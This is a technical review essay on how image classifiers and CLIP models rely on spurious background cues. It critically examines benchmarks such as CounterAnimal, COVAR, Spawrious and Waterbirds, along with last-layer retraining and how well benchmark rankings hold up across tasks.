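*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reported that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that those test sets flattered CLIP. Earlier researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, and CLIP's training data may have included some of the same images. They built CounterAnimal to look for CLIP's own weaknesses in unedited photographs:

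1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. The animals were all ImageNet classes.
2. They removed photographs with wrong labels, damage or several kinds of animal, and those in which the animal was hidden or did not fill most of the picture.
3. They labelled each background by hand as one of 14 kinds, such as snow, grass or sky.
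4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes in which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group for that class, and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Its average accuracy over all classes fell 30 points, from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. The other CLIP models in the paper's main comparison lost between 9 and 24 points.

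The fourth step exaggerates the drop for the model used for selection. Some of the difference between its best and worst backgrounds is due to chance, and choosing the extremes includes that chance variation in the measured drop. Prompt wording also affects the result. When Wang and colleagues replaced their single phrase, "A photo of", with OpenAI's set of prompts, the same model's drop on the same photographs shrank from 30 to 23 points.

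Their most striking claim is that classifiers trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP on these photographs. More accurate models tend to have smaller drops, so the size of the drop alone is a poor guide to robustness. The table therefore pairs models with nearly the same accuracy on the easy photographs. In the model names, B and L indicate the size of the network, and the number after the slash is the width of its image patches in pixels. LAION-400M and DataComp are collections of captioned web images.

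| CLIP model | Easy | Hard | ImageNet classifier | Easy | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 56.6% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | 80.9% | 63.3% | ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 89.3% | 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% |

The ImageNet classifiers are ahead in three of the four pairs, by 2 to 5 points. The hard photographs are ones that a CLIP model got wrong, so the test cannot fairly rank CLIP models against ImageNet classifiers, and the selection could account for a lead of this size. Wang and colleagues chose this bias deliberately to expose CLIP's weaknesses, and they left the selecting model's architecture and training data out of their comparisons of model size and data. *From What to How* (2025), by contrast, found CLIP more robust to spurious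 correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with writing in the image.

The more modest claim, that CLIP's training objective gives no special protection, has better support. Wang and colleagues prove it for a simplified model with two linear encoders, one core feature and one background feature. On conflicting examples, apart from a term that vanishes as the data grow, the error is at least

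1 − Φ(κ), with κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / s

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ² is the variance of the core feature, μ is the strength of the background feature, p is the correlation strength and s is a positive number. The theorem assumes that 2μ is at least σ² + 2 and that p is close to 1. This makes κ roughly zero or negative, so the model gets at least about half of the conflicting examples wrong. The result depends largely on these assumptions, which make the background a stronger signal than the object and the correlation nearly complete. In an experiment with objects on coloured backgrounds and a correlation of 80%, further training with CLIP's objective produced no more robustness than ordinary supervised training.

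### Are the hard photographs hard because of their backgrounds?

The drop on CounterAnimal may not be due to the background alone, because in nature the animal often changes along with its surroundings. Arctic foxes are white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so an arctic fox on grass usually has a different coat from one on snow. A flamingo with sky behind it is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. Vultures are in the sky in the easy group and in trees in the hard group. CounterAnimal has no matched control for such differences, such as photos of the same fox in the same coat on both backgrounds. Researchers still usually attribute the drop to the background. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, describes CounterAnimal as showing that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the scenery.

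Rubinstein and colleagues tested the usual explanation, that backgrounds cause the drop in accuracy, by removing them. They used software to outline everything in a photograph, then cut out the animal, placed it on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the picture. If the background caused the whole drop, the easy and hard groups should have become equally difficult. For a large CLIP model, the gap between them fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The background therefore seems to account for somewhat less than half of the gap, and the rest comes from the animals or from how people photographed them.

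Even the 6.5 points may include another effect, since enlarging the animal helps most where it was small. The researchers also used the true label to choose the outline, picking the piece that CLIP scored as most typical of the correct class. That should matter little here, because a method without labels left a gap of 8.8 points. The result also varies between models. In two of the more accurate ones, removing the background barely changed the gap, which stayed at about 10 points in one and 6 in the other.

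Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reach a stronger conclusion by examining individual mistakes. Their CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. They attribute only 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group to the background. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but these must be shares of errors rather than of all photographs, because the corresponding figure for confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, is 60.4%, which exceeds the model's error rate in either group.

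Background errors then occur on about 2.0% of all photographs in the easy group and 3.4% in the hard group. The 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap. In their experiment, Rubinstein and colleagues attributed more than four tenths of the gap to the background, though for a larger CLIP model.

### Assigning an error to the object or the background

Agarwal and colleagues call their method Cluster-based Concept Importance. It hides parts of a photograph from CLIP and measures how much its answer depended on each part:

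1. CLIP divides the photograph into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. An algorithm groups patches with similar numbers into clusters, which might correspond to fur, grass and sky.
2. For one cluster at a time, the method blocks every layer of the network from drawing information from those patches.
3. It compares the similarity between the image and the name of the predicted class before and after the blocking. If s is the original similarity and sₖ the similarity without cluster k, the importance of the cluster is wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ(s − sⱼ).
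4. The weights form a heat map. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines objects named in a text, marks the foreground. Whichever of foreground and background overlaps more with the heat map gets the blame for the error.
5. For errors assigned to the foreground, the language model GPT-4o decides whether the predicted class and the true class look alike.

When the researchers put noise in place of the pixels that the heat maps ranked as most important, CLIP's accuracy fell faster than with any competing method. This is good evidence that the maps find regions CLIP uses. The outlines are also accurate. On 12,419 ImageNet photographs, their overlap with the dataset's own annotations averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

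The step from heat map to cause is weaker, because the map explains the similarity to the predicted class and not the choice between that class and the right one. Suppose a photograph of a jaguar has these invented scores:

| | From the animal | From the background | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheetah (predicted) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Jaguar (correct) | 5.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

The method attributes the error to the foreground because the animal provides five sixths of the score for "cheetah", but CLIP would have answered "jaguar" without the background. Most errors on CounterAnimal are between similar species, where a small contribution from the background can decide the answer. GPT-4o cannot correct for this because it is given only the two class names and not the photograph, so a "fine-grained confusion" may also be a background error.

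The outlines also include other prominent objects, such as a bucket next to an animal, so an error caused by the bucket counts as foreground-driven. For these reasons, the share of errors that a different background would have prevented is probably higher than 6% to 7%. Removing the background is a more direct way to test this, which may explain why it showed a larger effect.

### COVAR: the same object in twenty places

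Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR ("controlled variants"), a dataset that restores some of the control. It starts with 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including vehicles and furniture as well as animals. They used the image-editing model Emu2 to put each object in 20 new scenes, such as a beach, a railway track and a living room, with instructions to leave the object unchanged. All classes get the same 20 scenes, so the background carries no information about the class, as in a randomised test set.

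CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these 33,000 images than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams).

Background-driven errors rose from 6.7% of all errors on CounterAnimal to 15.6% on COVAR, so the masking method responds when backgrounds become misleading. But CLIP ViT-B/16 gets 47.8% of the COVAR images wrong, and 15.6% of those errors is only about 7.5% of the images, less than a third of the 23.8 points that CLIP lost when the backgrounds changed. Either Emu2 damaged many of the objects, or the masking method misses most of the errors that a new background causes. A matched control, in which Emu2 redraws each object's usual surroundings, could separate the two explanations, but COVAR does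 not include one.

The full dataset adds 11 versions of each image, with the object shrunk, rotated, flipped, shifted or cropped, for a total of 396,000 images. Shrinking the object had the clearest effect on background errors. For the same CLIP model, it lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the background's share of the errors from 15.6% to 33.9%. CounterAnimal excludes nearly all pictures in which the animal appears small, so it may understate how much CLIP relies on the background in less carefully framed pictures.

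Agarwal and colleagues conclude from 18 models that size alone does not eliminate reliance on the background, since background errors still make up a high share of some of the largest models' mistakes. But that share can rise simply because a model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. On the images with new backgrounds, background errors account for 17.8% of mistakes by ViT-bigG, the largest model judging by its name, and 14.0% of mistakes by OpenAI's small ViT-B/32. The two models make background errors on about 6.8% and 7.3% of all these images, respectively, so the larger model makes slightly fewer background errors.

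### What other designs control

Natural photographs have none of the edges left by pasting objects onto new backgrounds, and they can reveal cues that models learned from web-scale training and that no designer would have thought to insert. But the tester no longer knows how strongly background and label are correlated in the training data, or whether only the background changed between test images. Other datasets give up different parts of that control. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses generated images to bring back the biased training set.

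| Dataset | What the tester controls | What stays uncontrolled | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal | The kind of background, by sorting photographs | Pose, coat, lighting and the bias in pretraining | Drops of 9 to 30 points for CLIP models |
| COVAR | Background, size and viewpoint | Damage from editing and the bias in pretraining | Average drop of 23.8 points |
| Spawrious | Breed, background and correlation strength | How the generator draws each combination | No method above 70% on the hardest split |
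| ImageNet-OOC1k | Object, scene and the distance between them | Effects of pasting and the bias in pretraining | Drops of about 9 to 19 points from nearest to farthest scenes |
| SpuriVerse | The presence of a cue in generated pictures | Which cues enter the test | Best model 37.9%, guessing 40.7% |

Spawrious contains 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery, all generated with Stable Diffusion. In its one-to-one version, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. At test, each breed appears on a background that was paired with a different breed in training. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds during training and the other two breeds share another two, so the background narrows the choice to two breeds but does not identify which one is shown. At test, the two pairs of breeds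 swap backgrounds.

None of the training methods that Lynch and colleagues tested exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest split with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They chose the splits by how badly ordinary training did on them, and offer no theory of why some are harder. They used a second model to caption the pictures and discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". Checking for "dog" would not catch a picture of the wrong breed.

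Unedited photographs can also supply a biased training set. Zaazou and Thomas rearranged CounterAnimal into pairs of similar animals, with animal and background completely correlated in training. For example, the training photographs might show one grouse-like bird only on snow and another only on grass. The tester then knows the bias in the final stage of training, but not the bias in pretraining. The animals' plumage and pose also still differ between backgrounds.

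ImageNet-OOC1k, from the study by Bersch and colleagues, returns to pasted objects but replaces the usual two conditions, such as those behind ImageNet-9's background gap, with a graded scale. Its 1,137 scenes are ImageNet photographs from which software removed the object. To measure how far a new object is from a scene, the study compares the object's class with the class of the photograph's original object:

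D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The vector uᵢ holds the weights that a classifier's last layer uses to score class i. Two classes are close if the classifier uses similar features to score both. The study standardises the distance between classes for each of ten ImageNet classifiers and then averages the results. Some of the 35 models it tested also helped to define the scale, but accuracy still declined when the researchers built the scale from separately trained features.

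The curves had a different shape when distance was based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings or on CLIP's representation of the class names. "Semantic distance" here therefore means how differently classifiers treat two classes, rather than how far apart their meanings are. The scenes alone also carried information, since six representative models still named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, out of about a thousand classes, when no object was present.

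SpuriVerse has only 1,364 multiple-choice questions, but it covers more than backgrounds and object names. Yang and colleagues designed it for large vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing tests. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might have caused, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. For each one, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

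On the 124 original pictures, the best of 15 models scored 37.9% (the abstract gives 37.1%), below the 40.7% expected from guessing. This is not very surprising, because every question had already misled GPT-4o and so has a tempting wrong answer. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The newest models date from spring 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

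The generated pictures with and without the cue provide a matched control, which CounterAnimal lacks. But Yang and colleagues also used these pictures to select the cases, so the difference in results overstates the typical effect of a cue. The selected cases still give an idea of which cues mislead such models. In 37% of them, the model answered according to the most eye-catching thing in the picture, and in 33%, according to objects that often appear together. Background context falls within the remaining 30%, so a test that varies only the scenery would miss most of these errors.

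## What a low score shows about learned features

A network that classifies a duck as a landbird because there is forest behind it may never have learned to recognise ducks, or it may recognise them well but give the forest more weight. Both kinds of network can get the same score on an out-of-distribution test, but they need different remedies. The first has to learn a new feature, while the second only has to give more weight to one it already has.

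Three claims about a network are therefore worth keeping apart, because none of them implies the next:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes the core feature | A new linear classifier, fitted to the network's internal features, predicts the core feature on images with a random cue | A network may have encoded it before it saw the biased training set |
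| The output depends on the core feature | The output changes when only the core feature changes | Other features may matter more |
| The output depends on nothing else | The output stays the same when everything else changes | Testers can only vary the cues they think of |

A low score with a matched control counts against the third claim. If the network gets every conflicting example wrong, the second claim is also in doubt. Neither result bears on the first claim, because a score reflects only the network's output. Randomised accuracy, the measure used on the MNIST–CIFAR collages, and masking parts of a photograph have the same limitation.

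### Refitting the last layer

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features z, and the last layer computes a score w·z + b, whose sign gives the answer in a two-class problem. Errors can come from the features or from the weights w. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two by replacing the weights and leaving the features alone. Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, has five steps:

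1. Train a network on the biased training set with ERM and measure its worst-group accuracy.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and compute z for held-out images in which the cue does not predict the label. On Waterbirds, these come from the validation set, with equal numbers from all four groups.
3. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one by minimising Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖₁, where yᵢ is +1 or −1. The second term penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to zero.
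4. Repeat step 3 on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.
5. Measure worst-group accuracy again on the same test images.

On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on balanced images raised its worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Training all the layers from scratch on the balanced images gave only 35.6%, so the frozen layers must have supplied most of the information about birds.

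Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the experiment in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and reported accuracy for every group. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% for waterbirds on land and from 86.5% to 91.3% for landbirds on water. It fell by 4.0 and 1.5 points in the two groups with matching backgrounds, as would be expected if the new layer gave less weight to the background.

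A second experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues needed no refitting. They trained networks at three correlation strengths and then showed them the test birds against plain grey:

| Correlation strength in training | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background removed, the output of all three networks still clearly depended on the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if positive scores mean "waterbird" and a duck contributes +2 and a forest −3, the network classifies the duck correctly on a plain grey background but incorrectly in a forest, where the total is −1.

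Most of the success of group DRO also comes from the weights of the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) refitted the last layer of networks trained with group DRO and with ordinary training (ERM). On Waterbirds, refitting raised the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of group DRO fell slightly, from 90.6% to 90.0%. Group DRO lost its 22-point lead, so its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

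### Where the features came from

The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many bird photographs, so they need not have learned about birds from the biased training set. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had not been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a new last layer to balanced images, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. Training on Waterbirds raised this by only about 4 points, to 92.9%.

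A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining, had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and refitting raised it only to 53.9%. Its low score did largely mean that it had not learned to tell the birds apart, probably because the training set is too small.

Izmailov and colleagues found that training on Waterbirds made even less difference for ConvNeXt Large, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. After refitting, its worst-group accuracy was 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

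The MNIST–CIFAR collages are a better test, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on them from random weights. When the correlation strength between digit and label was 95% or 99%, a refitted last layer recognised the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on collages without digits. The network learned the harder feature even when the digit conflicted with the label in only 1% of the training images. Vasudeva and colleagues' refitting results at 95% support the same conclusion.

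When the correlation was complete, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%, and refitting the last layer helped much less. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the digits alone and then refitted its last layer to recognise vehicles. It scored 61.4%. The network trained on whole collages did only about as well after refitting, so there is little evidence that it had learned anything specific to cars and trucks.

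Shah and colleagues' claim that networks ignore complex features therefore holds in the condition they tested, complete correlation with a much simpler cue. It does not extend to partial correlation, where a network can classify by the digit and still encode the vehicle. It also does not hold in every case of complete correlation. When the core feature was another handwritten digit, 7 or 9, refitting gave about 99% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for the control.

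Colored MNIST gives a less clear answer. In a version with five classes, each with its own colour, Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% when the correlation strength was 95%, and from 0% to 77.3% when it was 100%. A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. The 77.3% shows that the features contained a good deal of information about the digits, but some of it may have been there before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) decoded shape, colour and texture from untrained networks well above chance. An untrained network would therefore be a useful control here too.

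The original Colored MNIST may be harder for this method because shape is a noisier predictor of the label than colour. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that ERM learns core features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones, and that otherwise training can lower the accuracy after refitting.

### Features that mix digit and photograph

Refitting can succeed on the accuracy measure and still leave some dependence on the cue. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this dependence on the MNIST–CIFAR collages. They replaced the photograph in each image with one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed, adding up the absolute changes. They then did the same with the digit. With E_core and E_spu for the two changes, their *core effect percentage* is

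CEP = average over images of E_core / (E_core + E_spu) × 100%.

If replacing the photograph changes the output by 7 units and replacing the digit changes it by 3, the CEP for that image is 70%. A CEP of 100% means that only the photograph affects the output, and 0% means that only the digit does. The CEP measures influence on the output, not classification accuracy.

| Network | CEP of the output |
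|---|---:|
| ERM on biased collages | 69.9% |
| Same network, last layer refitted | 81.6% |
| Same network, last convolutional layer also retrained | 85.7% |
| Same network, new pooling step and last layer | 95.2% |
| ERM on collages without the correlation | 95.6% |

Refitting the last layer closed a little under half the gap between the biased network and the one trained without the correlation. The cue still clearly influenced the output, so the third claim, that the output depends on nothing else, remained false.

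Chew and Wang attribute this to *entanglement*, which means that a single feature responds to both the digit and the photograph. They trace it to *global average pooling*, a step in many convolutional networks just before the last layer. Until then, each feature is a map with a value for every location in the image. Pooling replaces the map with its average:

z_j = (1/HW) Σ A_j(h, w)

Here A_j(h, w) is the value of feature j at row h and column w of a map with H rows and W columns. Chew and Wang found that in most locations this value depended almost entirely on either the digit or the photograph. The average over all locations depended on both, and the last layer receives only that average.

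Their remedy replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small attention module computes the weights from the image, and they train it together with the last layer on balanced images. This raised the CEP to 95.2%, close to the value without the correlation. Retraining the last convolutional layer involved more trainable weights but reached only 85.7%, so the gain was not just due to having more of them.

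A linear layer can sometimes remove a cue even when the features are mixed. For example, if z₁ = c + s and z₂ = c − s, where c is the contribution of the core feature and s that of the cue, then z₁ + z₂ = 2c. The 81.6% measured at the output is therefore stronger evidence for the limit than the mixing in individual features. The CEP also counts every change in the output, including those unrelated to the class, such as changes from swapping one car for another. Photographs vary more than handwritten digits, which may raise the CEP.

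Accuracy improved less than CEP. On images with a conflicting digit, it was 67.5% with ERM, 75.6% after refitting the last layer and 79.0% with the new pooling. Chew and Wang also included the balanced images in the ERM network's training set, which makes this a stricter test of refitting than most earlier comparisons. On Colored MNIST, where digit and colour occupy the same pixels, the new pooling did no better than refitting alone.

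Le and colleagues had already reported mixed features in a study of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear in nearly half of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. Some features responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and the refitted layer still used some of these features. The evidence comes from heat maps of individual images, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

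Their accuracy figures also show how easy it is to blame a low score on the wrong cue. The ERM network did worst on malignant lesions without a patch, recognising only 64.4% of them. If the network took patches as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto malignant lesions should have lowered accuracy further, but it scored 65.0% on those. Fewer than one in eight training images were malignant, and this scarcity may explain the low score better than the patches do.

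In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found much less mixing. In networks trained on artificial data, almost every hidden unit that learned the cue kept responding to it, while other units learned the core feature. For image datasets, they refitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue, and few features had large weights in both fits. This does not necessarily contradict Chew and Wang, because a feature can respond to both parts of an image even if it has a large weight in only one fit.

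### Predictivity and availability

Two properties largely determine which feature a network uses. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the training label. For a spurious cue, this is the correlation strength. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. A feature can be more available because it is simpler or because it takes up more of the image.

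Hermann and Lampinen set the two properties against each other. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 carried a hard one based on "exclusive or", a rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and that no linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and the researchers varied the easy one between 50% and 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and then measured two things:

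- how much the network used each feature, from its accuracy when the other feature was random,
- how well it encoded each feature, from the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to its last hidden layer.

The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one even when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and the hard feature 90%. Unlike on Waterbirds, the linear classifier could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, and more flexible classifiers did hardly any better. A low score here would therefore have meant that the network had failed to learn the feature. With so few examples and no earlier training, the network had little chance to learn a feature it did not need.

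It can be correct to rely somewhat on a less predictive cue, because a second source of evidence may improve the answer. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore compared networks with a statistically optimal classifier. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave information about the label. The circle was the cue and the square was the core feature. When both were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle the larger it was relative to the square. A large enough circle had more influence than was optimal even when it was less predictive than the square.

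Backgrounds usually take up more of a picture than birds do, and the same study shows that this affects accuracy on Waterbirds. Accuracy on images whose background conflicts with the label rose when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour, even though none of these changes affected how well the background predicted the label.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for how a feature's availability and predictivity combine in a very wide two-layer network. Let a be the feature's scale in the input, which represents availability, and let μ be the distance of each class average from the boundary in standard deviations, which is higher for more predictive features. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. A core feature with a predictivity of 90% has μ ≈ 1.28, and a cue with 85% has μ ≈ 1.04, so the cue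 dominates once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. Linear networks have no such bias toward the more available feature. The derivation relies on several approximations and predicts which feature dominates, but not by how much.

In practice, a cue's availability is hard to separate completely from its correlation strength. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rises as its correlation strength increases.

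### Why complete correlation gives such extreme results

When the cue and the core feature both predict every training label, they are equally predictive, so which one a network uses depends on their availability. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) tested this on completely correlated collages by blanking out the half with the cue. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the cue was harder to learn than the core feature, so complete correlation alone does not make a network fail. When the cue was easier to learn, accuracy dropped to about 50%.

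An easy cue also slows down the learning of the core feature. In ordinary training, an image changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. Suppose one part of the network has learned a cue with correlation strength p and is exactly as confident as the cue justifies. It gives the wrong label a probability of 1 − p on the agreeing images, which make up a share p of the training set, and a probability of p on the conflicting ones, which make up the rest. The average push towards the core feature is

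p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

compared with ½ when there is no useful cue. The ratio is 4p(1 − p), a result that Qiu and colleagues prove for their artificial data. It is 0.36 at a correlation strength of 90%, 0.19 at 95%, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect, in which a feature that the network learns quickly leaves too little training signal for the others.

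This explains why a few conflicting examples matter so much. When the cue agrees with the label in 99% of examples, the core feature still gets about a twenty-fifth of the normal signal, and Qiu and colleagues found that networks given unlimited new examples eventually learned it perfectly. With a limited training set, the network may fit all the images before it learns the core feature. At 100% agreement, the signal fades as the network becomes more confident in the cue. Training can even remove information. Hermann and Lampinen found that when shape and colour both predicted every label, shape was sometimes harder to decode from the trained network than from an untrained one.

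Pretraining changes the outcome because the network already has the core feature when training on the benchmark begins. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained pretrained networks to recognise the background of Waterbirds images, with the bird as the spurious cue. When bird and background are completely correlated in training, this is the same problem as recognising the bird, because every label fits both. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the correct answer was the bird and 36.1% when it was the background. If the networks had used only the background, the first figure would have been close to zero and the second close to 100%. They used both features, whereas the networks trained on collages from random weights used only the digit.

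## How well the scores stand in for robustness in real use

Someone who needs a classifier for chest X-rays or camera-trap photographs can seldom try every training method, so they may choose one from a published ranking. The ranking helps only if the methods that do best on the benchmark also do best on the new task. Bell and colleagues compared 22 methods on the common benchmarks and found that the rankings often differ from one benchmark to another.

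### Rankings that do not match

In an analysis of worst-group accuracies from an earlier comparison called SubpopBench, the methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Their scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, animals and plants in settings such as grass, rock or dim light. Deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer on balanced images, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++. Scores on both benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so they were not bunched together at the top of either scale.

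The NICO++ scores may be based on very few images. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, three methods have worst-group accuracies of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. A worst group of 15 test images, with accuracy averaged over three runs, would give these numbers. One more correct answer in one run would then add 2.2 points, enough to change a method's place in the ranking. But such noise should pull a correlation towards zero, so it doesn't easily explain a negative one.

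It is also uncertain which method is best on Waterbirds. In the new runs, LISA, which trains on blends of two images, scored highest at 87.0%, but simply giving more weight to rare groups scored 86.7%.

### Three requirements and a measure of difficulty

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark that ranks methods:

- *ERM failure*: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
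- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- *Convergent validity*: the ranking should match those from similar benchmarks more closely than those from dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". They compare benchmarks by how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task for a given network:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

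X and Y are the images and labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a network after ordinary training, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with each image weighted by N/N_g, where N is the size of the training set and N_g is the size of the image's group. For a single image, K would be 1.32 if ordinary training gave the correct label a probability of 20% and reweighting gave it 75%. A K of zero means reweighting makes no difference, and a negative K means it makes the worst group harder to classify.

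The researchers checked the measure, K, by altering Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the correlation between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values of K across datasets, with a correlation of 0.97.

They also built two datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds puts the birds in front of urban or rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, and the continent is too hard to recognise to be a useful cue. The table gives the results, with standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference between their K values grows.

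| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CivilComments (text) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
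| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | – | – |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only on convergent validity. The difference between passing and failing is sometimes small, as with discriminative power, where Animals vs. Plants passes with a spread of 2.96 points and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16.

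Convergent validity is also partly circular. K measures how much reweighting helps, and several of the 22 methods reweight or resample groups. Benchmarks with a high K will therefore tend to rank the same methods highly, even if they have little else in common.

### What the verdict on ImageNetBG covers

ImageNetBG uses photographs from ImageNet-9 but has no labels for their backgrounds, so methods that need groups use the class labels instead. This puts birds against unusual backgrounds in the same group as birds against the usual ones. Group DRO, for example, then gives the most weight to the hardest class, which may be hard for reasons unrelated to the background.

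On ImageNetBG, the best method scored 78.2% in its worst group. If ordinary training did no better in its worst group, and its nine class accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, it could average at most about 80%. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9L scored 96.3% on the original photographs in 2020. The 78.2% and 0.65-point figures therefore probably come from different groupings, or from images other than the originals.

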